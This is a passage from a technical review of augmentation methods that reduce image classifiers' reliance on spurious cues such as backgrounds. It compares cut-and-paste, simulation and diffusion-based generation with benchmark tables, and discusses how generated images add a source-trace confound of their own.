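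The method makes two masks from these probabilities. It cuts out the bird with a strict threshold, which keeps as little of the old background as possible, and removes the bird from its background with a lenient one, because a leftover wing could lead the inpainting model to draw another bird. Roder and Schweighofer chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but an automatic rule gave almost the same results. The inpainting model, AOT-GAN, then fills the hole. Filling it with the picture's average colour instead lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by only about two points, so the method depends little on generated pixels.

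During training, the program rotates, resizes and shifts each bird before pasting it onto a background from the same dataset. To choose the background, it picks one of the two classes at random, then takes the background of a random image from that class. One class usually appears on water and the other on land, so about half of the chosen backgrounds show water. Choosing water or land with equal probability would be ideal, but it would require group labels.

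How the program chooses backgrounds has little effect on worst-group accuracy, because the background is independent of the pasted bird's label even if the program draws from all backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 93.8% with group labels, 93.0% with the class-based rule and 93.1% with a draw from all backgrounds.

Roder and Schweighofer tested the method on three benchmarks, each with a ResNet-50:

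- **Waterbirds**, both in its usual form and without the two bias-conflicting groups in training.
- **Spawrious**, the generated dog pictures. In the one-to-one tasks, with one usual background per breed, 10% of the training images come from a background that all breeds share. The many-to-many tasks, which tie pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds, have no such exceptions.
- **Spurious Vehicles**, a new set of 4,096 images from the text-to-image model FLUX.1-schnell. It shows sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Pairs of vehicle types share pairs of settings in training, and the pairs of settings are swapped at test.

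The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Group DRO uses group labels, and Chang and colleagues' method uses a pixel-level mask for every training image. The Waterbirds masks were the ground-truth ones, and the Spawrious masks came from the segmentation model SAM 3.

| Benchmark | Standard training | Group DRO | Chang and colleagues | AutoBackSwap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 82.2 | 85.7 | 93.0 |
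| Waterbirds, no exceptions in training | 33.4 | 27.6 | 79.1 | 92.2 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, easy | 89.1 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 88.9 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, medium | 34.5 | 54.9 | 70.4 | 72.5 |
| Spawrious one-to-one, hard | 71.7 | 80.1 | 74.9 | 81.4 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, easy | 81.1 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, medium | 50.7 | 47.3 | 77.8 | 78.0 |
| Spawrious many-to-many, hard | 51.3 | 47.1 | 66.7 | 64.3 |
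| Spurious Vehicles | 9.5 | 4.8 | 87.5 | 87.2 |

Background swaps help most when the training set has no exceptions. Group DRO gives more weight to rare groups but cannot create missing ones, and on Waterbirds without exceptions it did worse than standard training. AutoBackSwap creates the missing combinations, so it lost less than one point when the exceptions were removed. AutoBackSwap brought no improvement on the easy one-to-one task, where standard training already reached 89.1%.

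On Waterbirds, AutoBackSwap beat the method with true masks by a wide margin. On Spurious Vehicles and the two harder many-to-many tasks, the two methods differed by no more than the variation from run to run. AutoBackSwap reached 90.1% on Spurious Vehicles when it used pixel-level masks instead of its own detector, so the rough masks may lower its score there by about three points, though three runs are too few to be sure.

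Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, but they tuned the settings of all methods partly on worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels. For Spawrious and Spurious Vehicles, they derived the 400 rough labels from SAM 3 masks to imitate hand labelling. The detector is unnecessary when good masks are already available for every image.

A general-purpose model can be a simpler solution for familiar objects. Without training on Spawrious, CLIP reached 90.3% on the medium one-to-one task, compared with 72.5% for AutoBackSwap. On Waterbirds, CLIP reached only 31.5%. Roder and Schweighofer attribute its better result on Spawrious to the many dog photographs in web data and to a weaker link between dogs and particular places.

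### ForAug: changing the background, position and size in ImageNet

ImageNet photographs usually show the object near the middle and at a typical size, so a network can also learn to rely on position and size. ForAug, by Nauen and colleagues, varies both, as well as the background. Its first stage runs once, before training. Grounded SAM, which finds objects from a text description, takes the class and a broader category, such as "sorrel" and "horse", and proposes up to three masks. An inpainting model then removes the object under each mask.

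Six classifiers help choose the best mask. If p(object) and p are the average probabilities they give to the correct label for the cut-out object and for the emptied background, and s is the object's size relative to the background, the score is

log p(object) + log(1 − p) + 2 log(1 − |s − 0.1|).

A good mask therefore yields a recognizable object, leaves a background that does not reveal the class, and is not too large. The classifiers act as a validator in Alavi's sense, but they were trained on ImageNet and may rely on its shortcuts. If they recognize cartons by the watermark, a mask that includes it scores higher, and the watermark moves with the carton when the background is swapped.

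On each pass through the data, the second stage pastes every object at a random position onto a background from any class. It picks a size between the share of the picture the object originally filled and the share filled by the object it replaces, give or take 30%. Sometimes the network is trained on the original photograph instead, more often as training goes on. Preparing ImageNet takes about 240 hours on an H100 GPU, while the pasting lengthens each training step by about 1%.

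To measure reliance on position, Nauen and colleagues placed objects in each cell of a three-by-three grid and defined

centre bias = 1 − (average accuracy in the eight outer cells) / (accuracy in the centre).

The table compares training without and with ForAug. ViT-B and DeiT-B are the same vision transformer with different training recipes, and DeiT-B's recipe uses stronger ordinary augmentation. The last two rows come from the Corner-Cases test, here with objects 84 pixels wide centered in a 224-pixel image.

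| Measure (%) | ViT-B | DeiT-B | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.6 → 81.1 | 81.9 → 81.9 | 78.3 → 78.8 |
| Centre bias | 23.2 → 16.9 | 17.7 → 16.8 | 24.0 → 16.4 |
| Accuracy on the object's own background | 51.5 → 65.3 | 64.0 → 66.0 | 65.8 → 68.5 |
| Accuracy on a random background | 27.3 → 47.6 | 39.0 → 43.4 | 44.4 → 48.5 |

ForAug reduces these biases but does not eliminate them. Random backgrounds lowered ViT-B's accuracy by 24.2 points before ForAug and 17.7 after, while ResNet-50's loss fell only from 21.4 to 20.0 points. With objects 56 pixels wide, ViT-B improved equally on the objects' own backgrounds and random ones, so the gap stayed at 23.9 points. Sensitivity to object size also fell. On the objects' own backgrounds, ViT-B's accuracy on 56-pixel objects was 59% of its accuracy on 112-pixel objects before ForAug and 67% after. However, centre bias rose slightly,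 from 18.9% to 19.5%, in DeiT-S, the smallest model with the stronger recipe.

These tests use pasted objects, so the networks trained with ForAug may have done better partly because they had trained on composites. ForAug also improved accuracy on natural photographs, so this is not the whole explanation. ViT-B gained 16.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that earlier networks misclassified. After further training on photographs of aircraft, it identified aircraft models with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 71.7% without ForAug.

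Implausible backgrounds did not reduce accuracy on average. On ImageNet, a small transformer reached 81.4% with backgrounds from any class, against 80.7% with backgrounds from the object's own class. When trained on composites alone, the same network reached only 68.7%, about ten points below training without ForAug. Adding the original photographs raised its accuracy to 81.2%.

AutoBackSwap trains on composites alone and still improves average accuracy on Waterbirds, but the Waterbirds test images are composites too, so the result doesn't show whether accuracy falls on natural photographs. Keeping the original images in the training set prevents that loss on ImageNet, but it also preserves the usual link between object and background, which may be one reason why some reliance on the background remains.

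### Simulated scenes

A simulator avoids both masks and mismatched lighting, because it renders the whole scene from separate parts. Domain randomization, a technique from 2017, uses a simulator to vary lighting, textures and camera positions at random in training images, in the hope that real scenes will fall within the range of variation the model has learned to handle. In *Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation* (2020), Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues at Ford applied a similar idea to detecting empty parking spaces. They used a game engine to vary the time of day, clouds, shadows, ground texture and damage to the painted lines, then replaced part of a real training set with the rendered images, keeping its size constant.

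Their real training photographs all came from one car park in bright daylight. A detector trained only on these scored 91.4% in the same car park and 0% in another. The score is the F-measure, which combines the share of detections that were correct with the share of parking spaces found. When 40% of the training images were simulated, the score in the second car park was 11.6%. It rose to 32.4% when half were simulated images that a generative model had restyled to look like photographs. In a test on road lanes, simulated images raised the score on a second dataset from 49.8% to 66.9%, and restyled images raised it to 69.7%. The researchers chose the proportion of simulated images that scored best on the second dataset, so a developer without labelled images from the new location should expect smaller gains.

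## Images edited or generated from text prompts

A text-to-image model can create a scene from just a sentence, such as "a photo of a duck in a forest", whereas simulating a car park takes a game engine and someone to model the scene. The model can also add the light and shadows that a pasted duck lacks. However, the user has less control, since the model may draw a pond anyway or change the duck.

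### How a diffusion model makes and edits a picture

Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion produce a picture by removing noise in many small steps. During training, a program adds random noise to captioned images, and the network learns to predict that noise. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of each image, z₀, which a second network converts back into pixels. At step t the noisy version is

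zₜ = √aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε,

where ε is random noise and aₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. The training loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's prediction of it from zₜ, t and the caption.

To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise. At each step the network predicts the noise, taking the prompt into account, and the program removes some of it.

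Partial noising, the method behind SDEdit, starts from a photograph instead, adds a limited amount of noise, then removes the noise using a new prompt. At aₜ = 0.64, the noised image is 0.8 times the photograph plus 0.6 times the noise. Most of the layout survives, but the edit may be too weak to turn a lake into a forest. At aₜ = 0.04, the photograph's weight is only 0.2, so the lake can disappear, but the bird can change too.

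Inpainting avoids this trade-off with a mask M, which is 1 where the picture should change and 0 elsewhere:

zₜ = (1 − M) · z₀ + M · (√aₜ · z₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε).

Noise is added only to the masked area, which the network then fills to match both the prompt and the surrounding image. The mask can cover either the background or the bird.

The prompt sets the spurious attribute. To randomize backgrounds, the user writes prompts for several kinds of places and uses each one equally often with every class. The user must be able to put the bias type into words, which is easy for lakes and forests but not for the faint noise pattern of a particular camera.

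### The first broad test

Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, tested this approach on background, texture and demographic shortcuts, using Stable Diffusion 1.5. They made four new versions of each training image, with prompts that randomized the shortcut attribute. They trained on each photograph together with one of its new versions, so half of the images still had the original correlation.

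They compared five sources of new images:

- partial noising with SDEdit;
- generation from text alone, without the original photograph;
- ControlNet, which also gives the generator a drawing of the photograph's edges, so that shapes stay in place;
- InstructPix2Pix, a version of Stable Diffusion with extra training on editing instructions;
- retrieval, a search for real images in Stable Diffusion's own training data.

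The table shows the results for a ResNet-18. The background gap is the ImageNet-9 measure of reliance on backgrounds. Texture bias is the share of texture answers among answers that matched either the shape or the texture. The last column shows the loss of accuracy on CelebA faces when the usual link between hair colour and gender is reversed.

| Added images | Background gap | Accuracy on random backgrounds | Texture bias | Loss when hair and gender reverse |
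|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 22.3 |
| Partial noising | 9.6 | 73.3 | 55.5 | 12.6 |
| Text alone | 6.2 | 69.6 | 51.2 | 8.8 |
| ControlNet | 10.5 | 75.2 | 62.6 | 9.9 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 9.3 | 78.9 | 53.6 | 12.3 |
| Retrieved real images | 6.3 | 73.8 | 51.9 | 20.7 |

Generation from text alone has the best figure in every column that measures bias. Its small background gap is misleading because accuracy fell on both kinds of background, including a drop from 86.0% to 75.8% on backgrounds of the object's own class. InstructPix2Pix raised accuracy on random backgrounds to 78.9%. But RandAugment, a general-purpose mix of ordinary edits, reached 78.2% without using information about the bias type, and PixMix, which blends fractal patterns into the images, reached 79.8%.

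The results on faces are more convincing. With images generated from text alone, accuracy on the reversed combinations rose from 77.2% to 90.0%, while none of the ten ordinary augmentation methods exceeded 82%.

Retrieved images nearly matched the best generator on background and texture. Stable Diffusion's huge training set of web images already contains common objects in many places and materials, and real pictures have no generation errors. Retrieval barely helped with the correlation between hair and gender, perhaps because web images contain the same correlation. Yuan and colleagues note that a generator can combine familiar concepts in new ways, while a search can return only existing images. Searching also requires more than 200 terabytes of storage, while the generator needs about 8 gigabytes.

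Yuan and colleagues also trained classifiers on one kind of picture, such as photographs, and tested them on others, such as sketches. The wording of the prompts had little effect in these tests. With partial noising, four ways of writing prompts gave average accuracies between 60.8% and 61.2% over four benchmarks, compared with 54.8% for standard training. One exception was NICO++, where longer prompts from a language model beat minimal ones by about 2.5 points, probably because context names such as "dim" describe so little. The method used to make the images had a larger effect. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, accuracy was 83.7% with images generated from text alone, 76.4% with partial noising and 66.8% with InstructPix2Pix. Discarding the images that CLIP rated as the worst matches for their prompts did not consistently improve accuracy.

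The method requires knowing the type of bias but needs no group labels, even for choosing settings. Yuan and colleagues adjusted the generator by looking at a few images and always tested the classifier from the last round of training.

### Keeping the background and replacing the object

*Diffusion Driven Balancing* (DDB; Yazdan Parast, Azam and Akhtar, 2025) reverses the usual edit by leaving the background alone and turning the object, such as a bird in Waterbirds, into one of the other class. Diffusing DeBias, despite its similar name, is a different method that learns the bias from the data.

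1. *Learn a word for each class.* The generator stays fixed while an algorithm adjusts the numerical representation of a made-up word, until prompts with that word reproduce 20 to 40 example images of the class.
2. *Choose photographs.* The method takes the images on which a standard model has the lowest loss, since these are mostly bias-aligned. Among the 1,300 landbirds it chose, only eight were on water.
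3. *Replace the bird.* A segmentation model finds the bird from the word "bird", and Stable Diffusion 2 inpaints a bird of the other class. A landbird in a forest becomes a waterbird in the same forest, and the label changes with it.
4. *Discard failures.* The standard model acts as the validator. It must give the old class a lower probability than it gives that class's training images on average, and the repainted pixels must have contributed enough to the score of the new class.
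5. *Retrain* on the original and new images together, with extra weight on the new ones.

The method computes the contribution in step 4 with integrated gradients. It averages the gradient of the new class's score along a straight line from the original image x to the edited image x′. The contribution of pixel k is (x′ₖ − xₖ) times the average gradient at that pixel, and the method sums these contributions over the mask.

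The user has to name the core object but not the spurious attribute. Everything outside the mask, such as a lake or a fence, now occurs with both labels. The same steps work on CelebA, where the mask covers the hair. Changing the hair colour while keeping the face breaks the link between hair colour and gender.

Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.6% to 93.0% on Waterbirds, from 42.2% to 85.8% on CelebA and from 67.0% to 81.2% on MetaShift. The validator rejected 924 of 2,412 edited images on Waterbirds, and without this step worst-group accuracy there was 91.3%. The validator is an odd choice for this task because it relies on the shortcut. A standard model whose predictions did not depend on the bird would reject a valid image of a waterbird in a forest.

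The learned words matter more than the validator. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9% without them and 93.0% when the method learned each word from 30 images, but between 89.9% and 90.5% when it used 10, 20 or 40 images. The headline figure of 93.0% is therefore the best of several settings. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* lists the same method at 88.4% on Waterbirds and 78.2% on MetaShift.

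Diffusion Driven Balancing uses group labels for the validation set, but not for the training set as a whole. It uses these labels to tune its settings for worst-group accuracy, and the example images for the learned words can come from the validation set's rare groups.

### Fitting the generator to the training images

Stable Diffusion often fails to produce the rare combinations that augmentation needs. In *Harnessing Diffusion-Generated Synthetic Images for Fair Image Classification*, Basu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) prompted version 1.4 for waterbirds on land. More than half of the images contained water, even when they instructed the model to avoid it. The images also looked more natural than those in the Waterbirds dataset, where birds are pasted onto backgrounds, because the model had not been trained on that dataset.

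Basu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the generator on each group separately, in three ways. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. DreamBooth also ties a made-up word to the group's images. It was designed for a single subject, such as one particular dog, but a group like "blond men" is much more varied, so Clustered DreamBooth divides each group into clusters of similar images and trains one model per cluster. Waterbirds had three clusters per group and CelebA had 20.

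Each approach then generates 5,000 images per group and keeps the 75% that best match the class name and the group's real images, as measured by CLIP. A ResNet-50 trains on these generated images alone. Its last layer then trains again on the real photographs, while the earlier layers stay fixed so that they cannot learn the shortcut.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent on the original datasets and on versions in which 99.9% of the training images are bias-aligned. In UTKFace, a face dataset, the label is gender and the spurious attribute is age.

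| Method | Waterbirds | Waterbirds, 99.9% | CelebA | CelebA, 99.9% | UTKFace | UTKFace, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 63.7 | 29.0 | 47.8 | 31.7 | 74.3 | 31.0 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 23.5 | 88.9 | 27.2 | 81.6 | 30.5 |
| Stable Diffusion, unchanged | 74.6 | 69.9 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 62.0 | 67.8 |
| LoRA | 86.5 | 61.5 | 82.3 | 73.5 | 68.6 | 64.5 |
| DreamBooth | 89.3 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 57.9 | 66.9 |
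| Clustered DreamBooth | 88.1 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 76.0 | 60.5 |

All the fine-tuned generators need a group label for every training image. Group DRO uses the same labels, takes far less compute and does better on all three original datasets. The generators are worth the extra compute when the rare groups have almost disappeared, because group DRO then has very few images from those groups to reweight. In that setting, Basu and colleagues generated images of the rare groups with models fine-tuned on the common ones, for example by prompting a model fine-tuned on blond women to produce blond men. Leaving the made-up word out of the DreamBooth prompts gave more accurate pictures.

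This transfer worked poorly on UTKFace. Some pictures meant to show girls showed boys, and others did not resemble the dataset, so unchanged Stable Diffusion did best there.

On Waterbirds, the classifier reached 87.4% before training on any real photographs from the dataset, and retraining the last layer added less than a percentage point. Training on real and generated images together gave much worse results, 77.9% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA. Basu and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of image differ too much.

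### Objects that touch each other

Inpainting has another weakness in crowded scenes. If a program replaces a skier in a photograph with snow, the skis stay in the air. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, avoid this by regenerating the whole picture. Their method, DecoupleGen, fine-tunes Stable Diffusion 2 on one photograph at a time and learns three made-up words for it, one each for the object, the thing it usually appears with and the rest of the scene.

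Two losses train each learned word to represent only its own region of the image. One measures how well the word reproduces that masked region, and the other penalizes the word if its influence, as measured by the network's attention, extends beyond the region. A new prompt then combines an ordinary word for the object with the learned word for the scene, as in "a photo of a handbag" followed by the word for that background. The generated image can show the skis lying on the ground and still resemble the original. A segmentation model checks that the object is present and the companion is absent.

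Liang and colleagues tested DecoupleGen on COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with an object above images without it. For 20 objects with a strong usual companion, the results were:

| Training | Object without its companion | Object with its companion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.1 | 64.8 |
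| Higher weight on images without the companion | 28.2 | 59.9 |
| 18,000 images from inpainting | 25.3 | 64.8 |
| 18,000 images from DecoupleGen | 27.2 | 65.6 |
| 96,000 images from DecoupleGen | 29.5 | 66.4 |

DecoupleGen improves performance both on objects without their companion and on ordinary scenes. Reweighting the real images gives almost the same improvement on objects without their companion, but worsens performance on ordinary scenes. The segmentation check accounts for about 1.5 points of DecoupleGen's gain, since the score with 18,000 unchecked images was 25.7.

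There is weaker evidence that the classifier relies less on companion objects. When Liang and colleagues compared the probability it assigns to an object with and without its companion, the ratio improved for only three of 14 classes, so most of the gain may come from better recognition in general. The generated pictures also introduced new pairings, such as wine glasses with dining tables.

For photographs of a single object, DecoupleGen prompts the generator with the word it has learned for that object and a new context. On NICO, which has 60 kinds of object in six contexts, adding 229,000 of these images raised worst-group accuracy from 35.0% to 49.2%. Adding the same number of images from unmodified Stable Diffusion gave 33.5%. Feedback Guidance, a 2023 method that steers the generator towards images that a standard classifier labels with low confidence, also reached 49.2%, without fine-tuning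 the generator on each photograph.

DecoupleGen requires, in advance, the name of the companion or context and a mask for every region. It also requires, in effect, group labels, because it adds images until all combinations are equally common.

### Four backgrounds and a consistency objective

Generated backgrounds can also directly teach a network to ignore the background. *Breaking Spurious Correlations*, from July 2026, gives each training bird four new backgrounds. The general-purpose models Grounding DINO and SAM find and outline the bird, and the inpainting model FLUX.1-Fill paints the surroundings. The program then pastes the original bird back over the result with a slightly shrunken, blurred mask, so the bird's pixels stay almost unchanged. If Grounding DINO no longer finds the bird, the program discards the picture.

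Before the network learns any labels, it trains to match pictures of the same bird. Each training step takes two of the four versions of every bird in a batch and turns each picture into a list of numbers, z. For a picture m and its partner p, the loss is

−log [ exp(sim(zₘ, zₚ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zₘ, zₙ)/τ) ],

where the sum covers all other pictures n in the batch, sim is the cosine similarity and τ is a constant, here 0.2. The loss is small if the two pictures of one bird are more similar to each other than to anything else. The background is no help in finding the partner, because the partner has a different one and many other birds have the same one.

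The network then trains for two rounds with equal weight on every group before learning the labels with group DRO. Worst-group accuracy reached 92.5% on Waterbirds, 81.7% on MetaShift and 87.4% on a NICO++ task with foxes and wolves. The NICO++ prompts left out the two test contexts, autumn and dim light, so the gain on that task cannot come from pictures that imitate the test.

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell to 89.6% without the matching stage, and to 85.8% when every layer used the same learning rate. Much of the result therefore depends on how the network is fine-tuned rather than on the images. On the foxes and wolves, DFR reached 87.3% by retraining the last layer on balanced validation images, without generating any images.

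This method uses the bias type, an object name for the masks, and group labels for training and validation. The generated images need no manual group labeling because the prompt determines the background.

### Generating without a named bias

*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, September 2026) does not require this information. It assumes that images with the same shortcut have similar CLIP embeddings. The method groups the images within each class by similarity and learns a made-up word for each cluster while fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA. It then merges clusters whose words are nearly the same. On Waterbirds, one cluster of only 25 training images corresponded to a bird on the wrong background, although the method was given no information about backgrounds.

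SAGE generates as many new images as there are training images and favours small clusters. It picks a merged cluster G, with N(G) real images, with probability

(1/N(G)) / Σ (1/N(G′)),

where the sum covers all merged clusters G′. A cluster of 25 images therefore comes up 40 times as often as one of 1,000. A ResNet-50 trains on the real and generated images together. The generator then makes a second, smaller set with equally many images per cluster, and the network's last layer trains again on that set alone.

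Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.2% with standard training to 89.5% on Waterbirds, from 44.6% to 85.7% on CelebA, and from 64.2% to 79.1% on MetaShift. Without the last step, the larger set raised accuracy only to 77.5%, 49.8% and 70.3%, respectively. Using an equal number of images from unmodified Stable Diffusion, prompted with only the class name, lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 70.5%.

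Most of the improvement comes from retraining the last layer, so it matters whether real images would work as well as generated ones. Luo and colleagues started with a network that had standard training and retrained its last layer on different image sets, including a generated set and a set of real training images of the same size.

| Images for retraining the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
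|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced real training images | 80.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Generated images | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |
| Balanced real validation images | 89.7 | 62.8 | 69.5 |

On Waterbirds, using generated images gave results 5.1 points better than using real images from the training set, and 3.8 points worse than using real images from the validation set. The training images probably helped less because the network had already fitted them, including the exceptions, so they reveal little about its errors. The training set also has only 56 waterbirds on land, while a balanced set of 624 images needs 156. Generated images can substitute for new photographs of rare groups.

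The validation figure for CelebA seems to contradict this, but Luo and colleagues used a simplified DFR that retrains the layer only once. The full version averages over several balanced samples and reached 88.3% on CelebA. The number of generated images also matters. The Waterbirds result was 88.6% with 468 images instead of 624, and 84.1% with 312.

### Scores and what they cost in information

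The methods start from very different information. The table compares each method's worst-group accuracy with that of standard training, using figures from the method's own paper for both.

| Method | Named in advance | Masks | Group labels | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Core object | Automatic | Validation | Waterbirds 74.6 → 93.0; CelebA 42.2 → 85.8; MetaShift 67.0 → 81.2 |
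| Clustered DreamBooth | Bias type | None | Training | Waterbirds 63.7 → 88.1; CelebA 47.8 → 84.1 |
| DecoupleGen | Object and context | Object and context | Training | NICO 35.0 → 49.2 |
| Four backgrounds with matching | Bias type and object | Automatic | Training and validation | Waterbirds 70.8 → 92.5; MetaShift 61.3 → 81.7 |
| SAGE | Nothing | None | None | Waterbirds 73.2 → 89.5; CelebA 44.6 → 85.7; MetaShift 64.2 → 79.1 |

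Results for standard training on Waterbirds vary by 11 points between papers, so differences of two or three points between rows mean little. Comparing methods that use the same information is more useful. Among methods without group labels, SAGE beats the best alternative by 0.8 points on Waterbirds, 7.7 on CelebA and 5.6 on MetaShift. Among methods with group labels for the validation set, Diffusion Driven Balancing and DFR are about equal on Waterbirds (93.0% and 92.9%). DFR is ahead on CelebA (88.3% to 85.8%) but far behind on MetaShift (72.8% to 81.2%). With group labels for the training set as well, the four generated backgrounds beat group DRO by about one point on Waterbirds and almost 15 on MetaShift.

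Generation thus helps most on MetaShift. In the version these papers use, training images show cats only with sofas and beds and dogs only with benches and bicycles, so reweighting has no exceptions to use. All the test animals are on or near shelves. Worst-group accuracy is the lower of the model's accuracies on cats and dogs. Because the test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, a difference of one percentage point amounts to two or three images.

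The Waterbirds training set includes some images that break the usual pairing of bird and background, and on this dataset the compute-intensive generators have no clear advantage over cutting and pasting. AutoBackSwap also reached 93.0%, perhaps helped by test images that are pasted composites like the ones it creates for training.

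## Generated images bring a confound of their own

A classifier trained on both photographs and generated images may learn to tell them apart by a *source trace*, a statistical mark of generated images such as unnatural fine texture. The trace matters because augmentation often adds generated images mainly to the rare groups, so an image's source carries information about its label.

### Balanced totals, unbalanced sources

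Suppose a training set has 950 landbirds on land and 50 on water, and 950 waterbirds on water and 50 on land. Adding 900 generated images to each rare group brings all four groups to 950.

| Background | Real landbirds | Generated landbirds | Real waterbirds | Generated waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 950 | 0 | 50 | 900 |
| Water | 50 | 900 | 950 | 0 |

Half of the birds on water are now landbirds, so the background alone no longer predicts the label. Whether an image is real or generated doesn't predict the label on its own either, because half of the generated images show landbirds. But the two together predict it very well, because every generated bird on water is a landbird, while only 5% of the real birds on water are.

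A rule that follows the background in photographs and reverses it in generated images correctly classifies 3,700 of the 3,800 images, or 97.4%. When all the test images are photographs, this is the same as the old background rule, and it misclassifies every bias-conflicting bird. A deep network can express the rule because it can learn combinations of features, but a linear model with one weight for the background and one for the source cannot, since neither attribute helps by itself.

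Another common approach is to add the same number of generated images to every group. With 450 in each, again 1,800 in total, landbirds make up 26% of all birds on water. Background and label are independent among the generated images, but the photographs are as biased as before.

No choice of generated images avoids the problem entirely, as Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove. Let Y be the label, B the background and G the source, real or generated. If one class has more real images on land and the other has more on water, then

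P(Y | B, G) ≠ P(Y)

for every dataset that results from adding generated images. In words, background and source together always carry some information about the label.

This is because generated images make each class larger but cannot change the ratio of land to water backgrounds among its real images. For the label to be independent of background and source, that ratio would have to be the same in both classes. In the example, it is 19 to 1 for landbirds and 1 to 19 for waterbirds, so label and background stay correlated among the real images.

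The theorem does not show that a network will use this information. A network that couldn't recognize generated images could use only the balanced totals. The theorem also assumes that the original photographs stay in the training set with equal weight. If every training image comes from the same generator, the source is constant and predicts nothing, which is another reason to edit every image instead of only some.

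Reweighting can help too, but it has to treat each combination of background and source separately. Qraitem and colleagues point out that this doubles the number of groups. In the example, two of the eight groups would be empty.

### Evidence that networks use the trace

The clearest evidence comes from an extreme case where the image source alone predicts the label. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut* (2026) studies networks that learn new classes in stages without keeping the old photographs. At each stage, a text-to-image model supplies pictures of the old classes, while the new classes have only real ones. After this training, the network assigned most real photographs of old classes to the new classes. It could still tell the old classes apart when choosing only among classes from the same stage. The generated images had therefore taught it the classes, but the source trace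 overrode this knowledge.

The paper's remedy removes part of the trace from the network's features. The generator also makes pictures of the new classes, so that real and generated images of the same class are available for comparison. The method subtracts the average feature vector of each source, then finds the directions in which real images still differ from generated ones. If the columns of U are those directions and z is the centred feature vector, the corrected vector is

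(I − γUUᵀ)z,

where γ sets how much of the difference to remove. Removing all of it could also discard information about the classes. Because the generator never changes, directions found on the new classes should apply to the old ones as well. On four datasets, the full method beat others that keep no old photographs. The same correction might help with the generated birds, since the combined rule works only if the network can recognize the source, but none of the four datasets has a deliberate background confound.

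A correlation between source and label does not always do harm. *Synthetic Image Oversampling for Rare-Class Representation Learning in Deep Facial Phenotyping* (2026) tested generated images as extra training data for rare classes of faces. With the best amount of generated images, class-averaged accuracy on real faces rose from 87.2% to 89.2%. The correlation probably did not prevent this gain because the training data also included real photographs of the rare classes, which the staged training lacked. Overall accuracy peaked with a different amount of generated images, so the best amount depends on the measure.

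Generators can also distort the correlations in their training data. In 2022, Mikołajczyk, Majchrowska and Carrasco Limeros studied this in *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images*. They used generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of generator trained to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones, and labelled artifacts by hand in 6,000 real and generated pictures of skin lesions. The table shows how many pictures per 1,000 had a dark frame around the edge or a ruler beside the lesion.

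| Images | Frame, benign | Frame, malignant | Ruler, benign | Ruler, malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 57 | 251 | 211 | 287 |
| One GAN for both classes | 84 | 365 | 186 | 110 |
| A separate GAN for each class | 78 | 381 | 94 | 41 |

The GANs strengthened the link between frames and malignant lesions by more than the counts show, because the frames were almost invisible in generated benign pictures but large and black in malignant ones. The link between rulers and malignant lesions reversed, and rare artifacts such as dust and written dates disappeared.

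The effect on a classifier was harder to predict. Mikołajczyk and colleagues added 15,000 generated images of malignant lesions to the training set, then inserted frames into 7,530 test photographs. The frames changed an average of 129 predictions when the classifier was trained on real images alone, 223 when images from the joint GAN were added, and 59 when images from the separate GAN were added. The separate GAN thus made the classifier less sensitive to frames, although its images linked frames with malignancy at least as strongly. Counting artifacts in generated images therefore cannot replace testing the classifier.

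### Training on generated images first

Qraitem and colleagues avoid the combined rule by never training on both sources at once. Their method has two stages:

1. **Pretraining on generated images.** Stable Diffusion 1.4 makes equally many images for each group, from prompts that name both the class and the spurious attribute.
2. **Fine-tuning on real images.** The network continues training on the biased photographs.

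The source is constant within each stage, so it cannot help to predict the label.

They compared this with the two ways of mixing, using the same number of generated images each time. The datasets were UTKFace, CelebA-HQ and SpuCo Animals. In CelebA-HQ, the label is smiling and the spurious attribute is gender. In SpuCo Animals, small dogs usually appear indoors, big dogs outdoors, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. To vary the strength of the bias, the researchers removed images from the rare groups until 90%, 95%, 97%, 99% or 99.9% of the training images in each class were bias-aligned, though the lowest level for SpuCo Animals was 95%.

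The table gives worst-group accuracy on real images from SpuCo Animals, averaged over the bias rates.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Real images only | 30.6 |
| Real images, with generated ones added equally to all groups | 48.9 |
| Generated images only | 51.2 |
| Real images, with generated ones added to balance the groups | 59.5 |
| Real images first, then generated ones | 59.6 |
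| Generated images first, then real ones | 72.6 |

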